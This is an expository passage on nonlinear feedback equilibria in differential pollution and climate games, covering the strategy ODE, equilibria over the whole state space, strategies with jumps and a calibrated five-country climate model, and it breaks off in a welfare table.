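$$\rho V(x)=\max_u\Big[u-\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12x^2+V'(x)\big(u+(N-1)\phi(x)-\delta x\big)\Big].$$

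The expression in brackets is concave in $u$, and its derivative is zero at $u=1+V'(x)$. In a symmetric equilibrium the country itself also uses $\phi$, so

$$V'(x)=\phi(x)-1 .$$

The benefit of one more unit of emissions, $1-\phi$, equals the harm that an extra unit of stock does to the country, $-V'$. Inserting this into the HJB equation removes the maximisation:

$$\rho V=\phi-\tfrac12\phi^2-\tfrac12x^2+(\phi-1)(N\phi-\delta x).$$

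Two unknown functions remain, $V$ and $\phi$. The decisive step is to differentiate both sides with respect to $x$. The left side becomes $\rho V'$, which is $\rho(\phi-1)$, and the value function drops out. Collecting the terms that contain $\phi'$ gives

$$\phi'(x)=\frac{(\rho+\delta)\,(\phi(x)-1)+x}{(2N-1)\,\phi(x)-(N-1)-\delta x}.$$

This is an ordinary differential equation for the strategy alone. At almost any pair of stock and emissions, it gives the slope that any equilibrium strategy through that pair must have. Solving it requires no guess about the form of the value function. The quadratic payoff simplifies the algebra, but the same steps work for other payoffs with one state variable and identical players. If the players differ, the result is a system of linked equations, one per player. Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, notes that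 such a system may have no closed-form solution.

This shortcut requires continuous time. The HJB equation links the rule, the value and its slope at a single stock level. In discrete time, the Bellman equation contains the value at next period's stock, which may be some distance from the current one, so Jaakkola and Wagener observe that one cannot solve it piece by piece without knowing the whole value function.

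### Why nothing selects one solution

A first-order differential equation has one solution through each ordinary starting point, so we need to know what the countries emit at some particular stock to single out a rule. In a game with a last date, the terminal cost supplies this information. The infinite-horizon game requires only that the discounted value of the distant future go to zero, and every solution that leads the stock to a stable steady state meets this requirement. Dockner and Van Long trace the multiplicity of equilibria to the infinite horizon and this incomplete condition at infinity.

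The same equation explains why a single decision maker does not face this problem. With $N=1$, the denominator is $\phi-\delta x$, the rate at which the stock changes, and it is zero at every steady state. A rule can pass through a steady state with a finite slope only if the numerator is also zero, which happens at just one stock. With two or more countries, the denominator is zero along a different line, so a rule can cross the line of steady states, $N\phi=\delta x$, at many points, and each crossing gives a different long-run stock.

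One pair of stock and emissions makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. The equation does not determine a slope at this point, and two straight lines pass through it that satisfy the equation everywhere else. To find their slopes $k$, substitute a line through the point into the equation, which leaves

$$(2N-1)k^2-(\rho+2\delta)k-1=0 .$$

One root is negative and the other positive. The falling line is the linear equilibrium that a Riccati solver returns. Along the rising line, countries emit more as the stock grows, and at high stocks they would emit more than 1. No country would do that, because it costs money and adds to the pollution. The rising line is therefore not an equilibrium, but it bounds the nonlinear solutions.

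### Two countries with ρ = δ = 1

With $N=2$ and $\rho=\delta=1$ the equation becomes

$$\phi'=\frac{2(\phi-1)+x}{3\phi-1-x}.$$

Numerator and denominator are both zero at a stock of 0.8 and emissions of 0.6. The slopes of the two lines are −0.264 and 1.264, so the linear equilibrium is

$$\phi(x)=0.811-0.264\,x .$$

Its steady state is the stock at which $2\phi(x)=x$, namely 1.062. If the two countries maximised their joint payoff, the stock would settle at 0.667.

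For the other solutions, measure the vertical distance from a curve to each straight line. Below both lines, the equation has the solutions

$$(0.811-0.264x-\phi)^{0.391}\,(1.264x-0.411-\phi)^{0.609}=K .$$

Every positive constant $K$ gives one curve, and $K=0$ gives the two lines. If $K$ is below about 0.205, the curve crosses the line of steady states and can hold the stock constant. Dockner and Van Long, and also Rowat, derive implicit formulas of this kind for their versions of the game.

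The curve with $K=0.202$, for example, has a stable steady state at 0.9.

| Stock | Emissions that keep it constant | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.450 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.472 |
| 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.415 | 0.401 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.283 | 0.277 |

The two rules are almost the same at high stocks but differ near the steady state. Emissions always fall as the stock grows under the linear rule, whereas under the nonlinear rule they rise until the stock reaches about 1.05 and then fall. When the stock is between 0.9 and 1.05, both countries following the nonlinear rule respond to more pollution by emitting slightly more, but not enough to keep the stock at its higher level, so it slowly returns to 0.9.

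Both countries do better under the nonlinear rule than in the linear equilibrium. The payoff under the nonlinear rule can be computed from the formula for $\rho V$, without solving for the path. From a stock of 1, each country's discounted payoff is −0.145 in the linear equilibrium, −0.110 under the nonlinear rule and −0.069 under full cooperation, so the nonlinear rule achieves almost half of the gain from full cooperation.

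The comparison does not depend on this starting stock. For a given $x$, the formula for $\rho V$ is a parabola in $\phi$ with its lowest point at $\phi=(1+x)/3$, where the denominator of the differential equation is zero. The further a rule lies from that value, the higher the payoff to both countries. At every stock where they apply, the curves below both lines lie further from it than the linear rule does, so they give both countries a higher payoff.

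To find all the steady states that nonlinear solutions can support, set $\phi=x/2$ in the differential equation. The slope at a steady state $\bar x$ is then

$$\phi'(\bar x)=\frac{4(\bar x-1)}{\bar x-2}.$$

The steady state is locally stable if a small increase in the stock raises total emissions by less than it raises natural removal, that is, if $2\phi'(\bar x)<1$. This holds for every steady-state stock between 0.857 and 2. At 0.857 the rule is tangent to the line of steady states, and at 2 both countries emit as if pollution did no harm.

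Solutions with steady states in the part of this interval above 1.062 give both countries less than the linear equilibrium, because their curves lie between the linear rule and the lowest point of the parabola. The solutions that improve on the linear equilibrium have steady states between 0.857 and 1.062. All of the solutions meet the equilibrium conditions near their steady states, but later authors disagreed with the first ones about whether these solutions can serve as rules for every possible stock.

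### How the slope changes the incentive

As in the opening example, the linear rule weakens each country's incentive to limit its emissions, because the other countries cut back when the stock rises and emit more when it falls. Dockner and Van Long describe a country that cuts its emissions sharply, after which its neighbour responds to the cleaner environment by producing more.

Setting $N\phi=\delta x$ in the differential equation shows how large this effect is. At a steady state with stock $\bar x$ and emissions $\bar u$,

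$$1-\bar u=\frac{\bar x}{\rho+\delta-(N-1)\,\phi'(\bar x)} .$$

The left side is a country's benefit from emitting one more unit, and the right side is the resulting harm to that country. An extra unit of stock causes damage at the rate $\bar x$. How quickly this damage fades depends on how much the country discounts the future, how fast nature removes pollution, and how the other countries adjust their emissions. If their emissions fall as the stock rises (a negative slope), the effect is like faster natural removal, and a positive slope has the opposite effect.

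In the linear equilibrium of the example, the other country's reaction raises the effective removal rate from 1 to 1.264. An extra unit of emissions then costs a country 0.469, about 12% less than the 0.531 it would cost at the same stock if the other country's emissions were fixed. The nonlinear rule with a steady state at 0.9 has a slope of 0.364 there, so the other country's reaction lowers the effective removal rate to 0.636. An extra unit then costs 0.550, compared with 0.450 at that stock if the other country did not react.

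With a slope of zero, the formula gives the open-loop steady state, which is 1 in the example. One nonlinear rule has zero slope at that stock and leads there too. Lambertini and Palestini found the same coincidence in the sticky-price game. An observer therefore cannot tell from a steady state whether the players have committed to schedules or respond to the state.

Full cooperation requires each country to take account of the damage to all $N$ countries:

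$$1-\bar u=\frac{N\bar x}{\rho+\delta}.$$

Selfish countries could reach the same stock only if their rules had slope $(\rho+\delta)/N$ there. But a smooth rule makes the steady state stable only if its slope is below $\delta/N$, which is $\rho/N$ less than required. In the example, each country would have to emit one more unit for every extra unit of stock. Total emissions would then rise by two units and natural removal by only one, so any small excess of stock above the steady state would grow.

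### Patience and the cooperative stock

The gap of $\rho/N$ closes as the discount rate falls to zero. For two countries with $\delta=1$, the lowest stock that smooth nonlinear rules can approach as a stable steady state is

$$\frac{4\rho+2}{2\rho+5},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{2(\rho+1)}{\rho+5}$$

under cooperation. At $\rho=0$ both expressions equal 0.4.

| Discount rate ρ | Linear equilibrium | Open-loop | Lower end of the nonlinear range | Cooperation |
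|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.062 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.431 |
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.671 | 0.406 | 0.403 |

Patience also lowers the stock in the linear equilibrium, but only towards 0.8, twice the cooperative level. The linear restriction therefore matters most for the long-run stock when the players are most patient.

The limit has a simple form. As $\rho$ goes to zero, $\rho V$ approaches a constant $v$, the average payoff per unit of time, and the HJB equation becomes a quadratic equation for the rule:

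$$\phi(x)=\tfrac13\left(1+x-\sqrt{(1-2x)^2+6v}\right).$$

Dockner and Van Long also use the undiscounted case to show what nonlinear solutions look like before they solve the general case. Here the constant that no boundary condition determines is the average payoff $v$. With $v=0$, the formula gives pieces of the two straight lines, and the steady state is the linear one at 0.8, where the damage exactly cancels the benefit of production. Raising $v$ lowers the steady state until, at $v=0.1$, the rule touches the line of steady states at 0.4. Even cooperating countries cannot achieve a higher average payoff than this.

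In the opening example with two countries, smooth nonlinear rules can lower the stock from 1.90 in the linear equilibrium to just above 1.21, compared with 0.97 under cooperation.

Dockner and Van Long (1993) concluded from this limit that countries can sustain the cooperative stock with suitable nonlinear rules if the discount rate is low enough, and that "neither trigger strategies nor any kind of retaliation mechanism is necessary". A trigger strategy is a memory strategy under which players cooperate until someone deviates and then switch to a punishment. The nonlinear rules use no memory because they depend only on the current stock, so no country has to find out who caused an increase.

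But they do contain something close to retaliation. A country holds back its emissions because the others would emit more if the stock rose, or at least would not offset the increase. Jaakkola and Wagener describe the best equilibria of their climate game as punishments built into rules that depend on the stock alone. An accidental release of pollution therefore sets off the same response as a deliberate one.

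Dockner and Van Long did not recommend leaving pollution to uncoordinated governments. Their model assumes identical countries, complete information and no randomness, and even then the governments would have to settle on the same rule out of infinitely many. If one country follows the linear rule while the other follows a nonlinear one, neither is generally playing a best reply. The governments might therefore need to agree on a rule, although it would then need no outside enforcement. If the countries are impatient, binding cooperation is still better than any of these equilibria.

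Whether a discount rate is low depends on how slowly the stock changes and causes damage. Jaakkola and Wagener use five countries, an annual discount rate of 1.5% and a natural decay rate of 0.1% a year. In units that set the payoff coefficients to one, a unit of time is 417 years and the discount rate is 6.25. With these numbers, the formulas above give a linear steady state of 3.73 trillion tonnes of carbon and a lower end of the smooth nonlinear range of 3.45 trillion, while the cooperative level is 1.0 trillion. For climate policy at ordinary discount rates, smooth rules of the kind Dockner and Van Long studied would therefore lower the long-run stock only a little, and equilibria close to the cooperative level need rules with jumps.

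## Whether the nonlinear solutions hold on the whole state space

A feedback equilibrium must hold at every stock that a deviating country could bring about, and most of the nonlinear curves in the pollution game do not. Some stop at a stock where their slope becomes vertical. Others prescribe zero emissions at low stocks, where any single country would gain by emitting. If countries are patient enough and pollution does enough damage, a continuum of smooth nonlinear equilibria holds at every stock. In the example below, however, these equilibria achieve much less of the gain from cooperation than the curves that hold only over a limited range of stocks appear to.

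### Where the curves stop

With two countries and $\rho=\delta=1$, the differential equation for the strategy has the denominator $3\phi-1-x$. A solution curve that meets the line $3\phi=1+x$ becomes vertical and turns back, unless it meets the line at a stock of 0.8. The curve gives two emission levels for each stock on one side of the turning point and none on the other.

On the curve with a steady state at 1.5, each country emits 0.75 at that stock. Emissions rise steeply as the stock falls, and the curve becomes vertical at a stock of 1.49 and emissions of 0.83. It gives no rule for lower stocks. If one country stopped emitting, the stock would fall below 1.49 within about 0.013 units of time, and the other country's response would be undefined. If both countries followed the linear rule from then on, the deviating country's payoff would rise from −0.66 to about −0.41, so the curve is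 not an equilibrium with this continuation. Jaakkola and Wagener prove that no continuation can make such a curve part of a symmetric equilibrium with a continuous value function.

Mino and Tsutsui avoided the problem in the sticky-price game by defining each solution on its own interval of prices and comparing strategies only inside that interval. Rowat objects that in a Nash equilibrium no player can gain from any deviation, including those that take the state out of the interval or push an action to its limit.

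### Curves that reach zero emissions

The curves that improve on the linear equilibrium never meet the line of vertical slopes, but they have a different defect. The one with a stable steady state at 0.9 also has an unstable steady state at 0.812. Below that stock, emissions are too low to replace what nature removes, and they reach zero at a stock of 0.397. One can extend the rule to all stocks by letting both countries emit nothing below 0.397.

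However, the extended rule is not a best reply to itself. From a stock of 0.3, two countries that follow it never emit again, and each gets a payoff of −0.015. A country that instead emitted 0.3 forever, keeping the stock constant, would get 0.21. The HJB equation has a solution along the whole curve, but at low stocks this solution contains the term $0.137/x$ and is not the payoff from following the rule. At a stock of 0.1 it gives a value of 1.36, although no country can get more than 0.5.

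The extended rule is still a Nash equilibrium from any starting stock of at least 0.812. No deviation can earn more than the value given by the solution of the HJB equation, and a country that follows the rule earns exactly that much if the stock moves to 0.9 or stays at 0.812. The rule therefore resembles the imitated commitment in Starr and Ho's two-stage game, which was an equilibrium from the initial state but not from every state.

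Dockner and Van Long claimed that patient countries can sustain the cooperative stock. Rubio and Casino (2002), in *A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control*, found that this is true only if the stock starts above the cooperative level. The shape of the curves probably explains this condition. As the discount rate falls, the best curve nearly touches the line of steady states at the cooperative stock but lies below it on both sides, so the stock falls toward the cooperative level if it starts higher and falls further away if it starts lower.

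### Rowat's model and the catching-up criterion

Rowat asked which solutions remain if a strategy has to cover every positive stock. The model has two identical countries, and country $i$'s payoff per unit of time is

$$-(u_i-\xi)^2-\nu(x-z)^2 .$$

Here $\xi$ is the emission level a country would choose if pollution did no harm, $z$ is the stock it prefers, and $\nu$ is the weight on the stock. Emissions cannot be negative, but they have no upper limit. The pollution game in the earlier sections is the case $\xi=1$, $z=0$ and $\nu=\gamma$, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

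Without an upper limit, a country can make the stock grow so fast that the other's discounted payoff is minus infinity whatever the other does. Every action would then count as a best reply, and two countries that ruined each other in this way would be in equilibrium. To exclude such cases, Rowat uses the catching-up criterion, which compares the payoffs accumulated up to a date $T$ and then lets $T$ grow. Write $J_T(u)$ for a country's discounted payoff up to $T$ under the plan $u$, with the other country's rule fixed. The plan is optimal if, for every feasible alternative $\tilde u$,

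$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\,\big[J_T(u)-J_T(\tilde u)\big]\ge 0 .$$

In other words, for any alternative and any margin $\varepsilon$, there is a date after which the plan never trails the alternative by more than $\varepsilon$. The restricted intervals in Mino and Tsutsui's analysis served a similar purpose, because they bounded the state, which keeps discounted payoffs finite.

### When a continuum of equilibria exists

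Rowat tests each type of solution and rules out the curves that become vertical, because they stop being functions of the stock. The rising straight line and the curves above both lines are also ruled out, because emissions along them eventually exceed $\xi$. The falling line, kinked where emissions reach zero, is always an equilibrium. The curves below both lines are equilibria if and only if they do not prescribe negative emissions as the stock approaches zero, which is the problem with the curve whose steady state is 0.9.

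A continuum of such curves exists if the rising line itself is above zero at a stock of zero. In terms of the parameters, this means

$$\frac z\xi<\frac23\cdot\frac{3\nu+(\delta+\rho)(\delta-\rho-R)}{\nu(\rho+R)},\qquad R=\sqrt{(2\delta+\rho)^2+12\nu}.$$

The right-hand side falls as the discount rate rises, so patience makes the condition easier to meet, but it may not be enough. With $z=0$, no positive discount rate satisfies the condition unless $\nu$ exceeds $\delta^2$. (A footnote in the paper reverses this inequality.) The condition therefore fails at every positive discount rate in the example with $\rho=\delta=\nu=1$. For games in which the rising line reaches zero emissions at a positive stock, Jaakkola and Wagener prove that the linear strategy with its kink at zero is the only continuous symmetric equilibrium.

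Rowat writes that Rubio and Casino had already identified the condition for a continuum but had not properly established the result, because they did not require strategies to cover the whole state space. Rowat's own 2000 thesis contained the same condition but had a different gap, because it overlooked payoffs of minus infinity.

In the opening two-country example, with $\gamma=0.25$ and $\delta=0.4$, the condition holds for discount rates below about 0.067. The steady states below show how much the full state space matters.

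| Discount rate | Cooperation | Lower end, local curves | Lower end, curves valid at every stock | Linear equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.21 | no such curves | 1.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| approaching 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.59 |

Rowat compares the effect of patience to a folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain efficient outcomes. The resemblance is weak in this example because, even in the limit of perfect patience, the curves valid at every stock close only about a quarter of the gap between the linear steady state and the cooperative one.

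In the undiscounted limit, a country's average payoff is the same from every starting stock, so we can evaluate it at a stock of zero, where it equals $\tfrac32\phi(0)^2-\phi(0)$. For a rule that lies below the rising line and prescribes no negative emissions, this expression is at most zero, so such a rule cannot reach the cooperative average of 0.069. The linear equilibrium gives −0.049.

### The piecewise linear limit

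Rowat also found an equilibrium that earlier work had not reported. As the curves move up towards the two straight lines, they approach a rule that follows the rising line to the point where the lines cross and the falling line after it. At a discount rate of 0.05, the opening example gives

$$\phi(x)=\min\{\,0.014+0.463x,\;\; 0.636-0.180x\,\}$$

until emissions reach zero. The two pieces meet at a stock of 0.97. Since the steady state lies on the falling piece, the long-run stock is the same as in the linear equilibrium, 1.68. The rules differ only at low stocks, where countries using the kinked rule emit less and let emissions rise with the stock. Starting from a stock of zero, each country's discounted payoff is −0.28 under the kinked rule and −0.58 under the linear one. From any stock above 0.97 the two payoffs are the same.

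A Riccati solver returns only the falling line, so it would miss this rule.

### Removing the lower bounds

These equilibria depend on the bounds that prevent negative emissions and stocks. Without the bounds, the rising line would continue down to cross the line of steady states. This crossing is an unstable steady state, and below it the stock would keep falling. In the opening example with a discount rate of 0.05, the crossing is at a stock of −0.053 and emissions of −0.011. Such values can make sense if countries are able to remove pollution and $x$ measures the difference from some reference level.

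Rowat shows that the nonlinear equilibria disappear once the bounds are low enough to allow the crossing. In this example, they disappear if a country can remove pollution equal to just over 1% of what it would emit if pollution did no harm, and the stock can fall slightly below its reference level. As both bounds go to minus infinity, only the linear equilibrium remains among the strategies Rowat considers. This limit is the textbook LQ game, in which states and actions are unrestricted.

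The disappearance of the nonlinear solutions is specific to this pollution game and does not extend to every LQ game. In *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Nguyen (2016) found that a discounted LQ game with one state variable typically has either one or infinitely many feedback equilibria. They also proved that each of these equilibria has a nearby counterpart if the dynamics and costs become slightly nonlinear.

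### Which strategies the players may use

A differential game also has to specify which strategies the players may choose, including those that don't form an equilibrium. This is awkward because a player's best reply may be discontinuous, but if both players use discontinuous strategies, those strategies may not determine how the state moves.

One approach allows only continuous rules. If their slopes are also bounded, every combination of rules produces exactly one path for the stock, so one can compute the payoffs. But the best reply to a smooth rule can be discontinuous. At some stock, called a Skiba point, a country may be indifferent between cutting emissions to move towards a cleaner environment and emitting more and letting the stock rise. It prefers the first plan just below that stock and the second just above it. Jaakkola and Wagener note that such points arise for a broad range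 of opponents' rules, and a player who may use only continuous rules then has no best reply.

When some rules have no best reply, an equilibrium in which each player does have one is still valid, but a search among continuous rules can miss equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener report that in some games, requiring continuity leaves no symmetric equilibrium that covers every state.

The other approach allows strategies with jumps but excludes combinations that leave the equation for the stock without a solution. Suppose, in the example with $\delta=1$, that each country emits 1 when the stock is below 1 and nothing otherwise. The stock then rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above, so once it reaches 1 it cannot move away. It cannot stay there either, because that would take total emissions of 1 and the rules prescribe zero. No path satisfies the equation for the stock, so the countries'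 payoffs are undefined. Treating the outcome as rapid switching between emissions of 0 and 1 would give each country an average benefit from production of 0.25, whereas steady emissions of 0.5 would give 0.375.

The same rule causes no difficulty if the other country always emits 1, since the stock then rises to 1 and stays there. Under the ban, a country may therefore use the rule against one opponent but not another. Rowat acknowledges that feasibility in the model depends on the other player's actions. According to Jaakkola and Wagener, Pierre Bernhard argued in a 2024 article that such a model is no longer a noncooperative game. In John Nash's definition, each player chooses from a set of strategies that does not depend on what the others choose at the same time.

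The objection can affect results as well as definitions. Jaakkola and Wagener cite Klein and Rady's model of learning, in which the ban itself sustains some of the equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener avoid the need for a ban by defining a path and a payoff for every combination of rules with finitely many jumps.

### What remains of the earlier claims

Bernhard (2025) concludes in *Nonlinear Strategies in Symmetrical Two-person Scalar LQ* that Mino and Tsutsui did not prove what they claimed. Each of their solutions satisfies the equilibrium conditions inside an interval of prices, and the interval differs between solutions. If the game ended when the price left the interval, it would need a final payoff at that point and would no longer be the infinite-horizon game they set out to solve.

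Their method is still useful for finding candidates, but each candidate has to pass the test at every state. Rowat gives the corresponding condition for the sticky-price game and finds that very slow price adjustment eliminates the nonlinear candidates. Conclusions that rely on the whole continuum in that game, such as Lambertini and Palestini's on export restraints, therefore need to be checked against his condition.

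Bernhard considers the result in Rowat's paper "misnamed as a perfect equilibrium" but adds that the example "can easily be saved". One way to save it is to cap emissions at $\xi$, which keeps payoffs finite, and let both countries choose any continuous rule with a bounded slope. Every pair of rules then has a payoff. Any schedule of emissions played against an equilibrium rule also produces exactly one path for the stock, so a deviating country can choose any schedule. With these restrictions, the continuum and its piecewise linear limit are still equilibria for the parameters that satisfy the condition.

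Dockner and Van Long's claim that patient countries can sustain the cooperative stock is true only in a weaker form. With smooth rules, countries can sustain it in a Nash equilibrium from high enough starting stocks, but not in a feedback equilibrium from every stock. If the stock started above the cooperative level, no government would gain by deviating from such a rule. But if an accident or a mistake left the environment much cleaner than planned, governments would have reason to abandon the rule.

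## How much welfare the linear equilibrium gives up in a climate game

In a climate game with five identical countries, the linear equilibrium achieves a little over half of the welfare gain available from full cooperation. The best equilibria achieve 80% to 100% of it, depending on how much carbon is in the atmosphere at the start. Jaakkola and Wagener obtained these figures by constructing the symmetric equilibria, in which all countries follow the same rule, while letting emissions jump at certain levels of atmospheric carbon. Among the symmetric equilibria whose value function is continuous, the linear one gives the countries the lowest payoff.

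### Payoffs when strategies jump

Jaakkola and Wagener's construction covers the combinations of rules under which the equation for the stock has no ordinary solution. Suppose the stock rises by 3 units a year below a level $\bar x$ and falls by 1 unit a year above it. They call this a push-push situation because the stock moves towards $\bar x$ from both sides.

Now suppose that the countries react to a crossing only when the stock is a small distance $\varepsilon$ past $\bar x$. The stock then bounces between $\bar x-\varepsilon$ and $\bar x+\varepsilon$, rising for a quarter of the time and falling for the other three quarters. In general, if the rate of change is $f_->0$ below $\bar x$ and $f_+<0$ above it, the countries use their lower-side actions for a fraction

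$$\mu=\frac{|f_+|}{|f_-|+|f_+|}$$

of the time. This fraction does not depend on $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the path becomes a constant stock at $\bar x$. Each country's payoff per unit of time is then $\mu$ times the payoff from its action just below $\bar x$, plus $1-\mu$ times the payoff from its action just above.

Mathematicians call such a path a Filippov solution. The definition replaces the rate of change at $\bar x$ with the interval between $f_-$ and $f_+$. If the stock is pushed toward $\bar x$ from both sides, this interval contains zero, so the stock can stay at $\bar x$. If the stock moves away from $\bar x$ on both sides, several paths can start there, and a player's payoff is the highest that any of these paths gives.

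Every combination of rules now has a payoff for every player, which removes the need for the bans that Bernhard criticised.

### Best replies in the larger class

Jaakkola and Wagener allow rules with finitely many jumps. A rule must be analytic between jumps, and its level and slope must approach finite limits on each side of a jump. This class includes linear rules kinked at zero emissions and the smooth nonlinear curves.

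Jaakkola and Wagener (2023), in *Differential Games of Public Investment*, give an example in which the best reply to a smooth rule jumps. When country 2 follows the rule $\beta x-x^2/(1+x^2)$, country 1's best reply has a Skiba point for a range of parameters. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) also reports a discontinuous strategy, in a computed feedback equilibrium of a two-player model. The solution was tested at 100 randomly chosen states and was highly accurate at most of them. The exceptions were near the jump.

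Jaakkola and Wagener's first theorem is that, for almost every combination of opponents' rules, a player has exactly one best reply, which belongs to the same class as those rules. Linear rules have nearly the same closure property in LQ games, but the theorem covers a much larger class of rules and does not require quadratic payoffs. It assumes that the players' actions add up in the equation for the state, that each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, and that the stock is harmful. The exceptions form a shy set, which is the counterpart in a space of functions to a set with zero volume.

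An example that violates the assumptions shows what could go wrong. Three players choose actions between −1/2 and 1, the state moves by the sum of the actions, and each player's payoff per unit of time is $a_i^2-x^2$. Two of them play 1 when the state is below 2/3 and −1/2 when it is above. At 2/3, the third player would like to play 1 forever, which can hold the state still if the other two each play −1/2. But its best rule away from 2/3 jumps exactly as the other players' rules do. At 2/3, that rule amounts to alternating between 1 and −1/2, which yields an average $a_i^2$ of 0.5 instead of 1. No rule in the class therefore produces the third player's best plan, even though that plan exists.

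### When a rule with jumps is an equilibrium

Apart from the exceptional cases, a common rule $\phi$ is a symmetric equilibrium if and only if it meets five conditions. First, the rule must satisfy the differential equation for the strategy wherever emissions are strictly between their lower and upper limits, and where emissions are at a limit, no country may gain by moving its own off it. Second, a country's value must fall as the stock rises. Third, where the rule jumps, that value must be at least as high as the country could get by holding the stock there. Fourth, there can be no push-push points. Fifth, the value function can jump only where no country acting alone can bring the stock back to the better side.

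Concavity rules out push-push points, because a country that alternates between high and low emissions would get more from emitting the average all the time. An abrupt cut that stops a rising stock must therefore lower emissions to exactly the amount that nature removes. A deeper cut would make the stock fall back, and the countries would start alternating.

The remaining conditions are easier to apply with the function $G(x,a)$, which Jaakkola and Wagener call the game Hamiltonian. $G$ is the right-hand side of the earlier formula for $\rho V$, with emissions $a$ in place of $\phi$. Where emissions are strictly between their limits, an equilibrium rule satisfies $\rho V(x)=G(x,\phi(x))$. For a given stock, $G$ is a parabola in $a$. If the value function is continuous, $G$ must have the same value on both sides of a jump. The two emission levels are then equally far from the parabola's lowest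 point, so the level before the jump determines the level after it.

### Why the linear equilibrium gives the lowest payoff

Emissions in this version of the game range from zero to the level a country would choose if pollution did no harm. The linear rule, $\phi_1$, has a kink where emissions reach zero. For the parameters of the climate game, it is the only continuous equilibrium, because every other continuous candidate prescribes either zero emissions at low stocks or maximum emissions at high ones. Zero emissions at low stocks can't be part of an equilibrium because, as explained earlier, any single country would gain by emitting. A country would choose maximum emissions at high stocks only if extra carbon did no harm there.

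There are many discontinuous equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener prove that each of them gives every country at least as much as $\phi_1$, from every starting stock, provided that its value function is continuous. To compare an equilibrium $\phi$ with the linear one, they define

$$\Delta(x)=G(x,\phi(x))-G(x,\phi_1(x)).$$

Up to the factor $\rho$, this is the difference between the two values. The equilibrium condition gives the slope of $G$ along any equilibrium rule as $\rho(\phi-1)$, so

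$$\Delta'(x)=\rho\,\big(\phi(x)-\phi_1(x)\big).$$

Let $x_s$ be the stock at which the falling and rising straight lines cross. At $x_s$ the linear rule is at the lowest point of the parabola, so no other rule can have a smaller $G$ there, and $\Delta(x_s)\ge0$.

Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that $\Delta$ is negative at some stock $x_0$ below $x_s$. At such stocks the linear rule lies above the lowest point of the parabola, so a smaller $G$ means lower emissions under $\phi$ than under $\phi_1$, which makes $\Delta'$ negative. Since $G$ is continuous even where emissions jump, $\Delta$ keeps falling as the stock rises from $x_0$. It is therefore still negative at $x_s$, which is impossible. If $x_0$ is above $x_s$, the same argument works in the other direction.

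The proof depends on the requirement that an equilibrium rule be defined at every stock. The pollution game has local curves with payoffs below those of the linear equilibrium, but none can continue past $x_s$.

The result does not depend on quadratic payoffs either. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in the working paper *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, proved it for a version of the game with a more general damage function, in which countries' demand for fossil fuel responds little to its cost. The continuous equilibrium in this version is not linear, but it is again the worst of the symmetric equilibria with a continuous value function. They conclude that we should not expect players who understand the game and can talk beforehand to play this equilibrium.

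### The calibrated model

As before, the five countries discount at 1.5% a year and nature removes 0.1% of the carbon stock annually. The stock starts at 0.5 trillion tonnes, and the countries would together emit 10 billion tonnes a year if they ignored the damage. Jaakkola and Wagener chose the remaining parameters so that full cooperation leads to a stock of 1.0 trillion tonnes and a current social cost of carbon of $400, which is the harm that one more tonne does to all countries together.

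They describe the calibration as stylised. They matched the stocks to cumulative emissions, and the model has no separate temperature variable. They use it to test whether the choice of equilibrium has a large effect at ordinary discount rates, not to predict the climate.

In the linear equilibrium, each country initially emits 1.70 billion tonnes a year. The stock reaches about 1.2 trillion tonnes after a century and approaches 3.73 trillion in the long run. At today's stock, an extra tonne costs the country that emits it about $100, a quarter of the social cost under cooperation.

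### A good equilibrium, step by step

The table shows the equilibrium that is best for the countries when the stock starts at 0.5 trillion tonnes. Jaakkola and Wagener report the stocks at which emissions jump, the date of the first jump and the emissions after it. The other emission levels follow from their equations.

| Stock (trillion tonnes) | Emissions per country (billion tonnes a year) | Movement of the stock |
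|---|---|---|
| 0.50, today | 1.79 | rises quickly |
| just below 0.61 | 1.79 | rises quickly |
| 0.61 | 0.12 | stays constant |
| just below 0.65 | 0.27 | rises slowly |
| just above 0.65 | 1.65 | rises quickly |
| 3.73 | 0.75 | stays constant |

For about 13 years the countries emit slightly more than in the linear equilibrium. When the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes, they all cut their emissions by 93% at once, to the amount that nature removes. If nobody deviates, the stock stays there.

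If a country emits too much and pushes the stock above 0.61 trillion tonnes, all countries raise their emissions a little, and the stock slowly rises. Once it reaches 0.65 trillion tonnes, emissions jump back to the linear rule, and the stock rises towards 3.73 trillion tonnes. The threat of returning to the linear equilibrium supports the good outcome.

In the model, an overshoot grows by about 1.7% a year at first, so an overshoot of one billion tonnes would take more than two centuries to push the stock to 0.65 trillion tonnes. This slow drift still deters the countries from overshooting, because the overshoot grows slightly faster than the 1.5% a year at which they discount the future. Near 0.61 trillion tonnes, any one country could undo the overshoot by emitting nothing for some years, but none would gain from doing so.

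Just before the common cut, an extra tonne of carbon costs the country that emits it about $70, because its main effect is to bring the cut forward. Just after the cut, an extra tonne costs that country about $640, because it starts the drift. A country therefore has little reason to limit its emissions on the way to 0.61 trillion tonnes, but a strong reason to stop there.

If the stock instead falls slightly below 0.61 trillion tonnes, the countries' emissions jump and quickly bring it back to that level. The steady state is therefore stable against small decreases in the stock but not against small increases.

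### The size of the loss

Jaakkola and Wagener measure welfare against business as usual, in which each country emits as if carbon did no harm. The best equilibrium for a given starting carbon stock closes between half and all of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation.

The formulas give these values for today's stock of 0.5 trillion tonnes:

| Outcome | Gain per country (trillion dollars) | Share of the cooperative gain |
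|---|---|---|
| Linear equilibrium | 26 | 55% |
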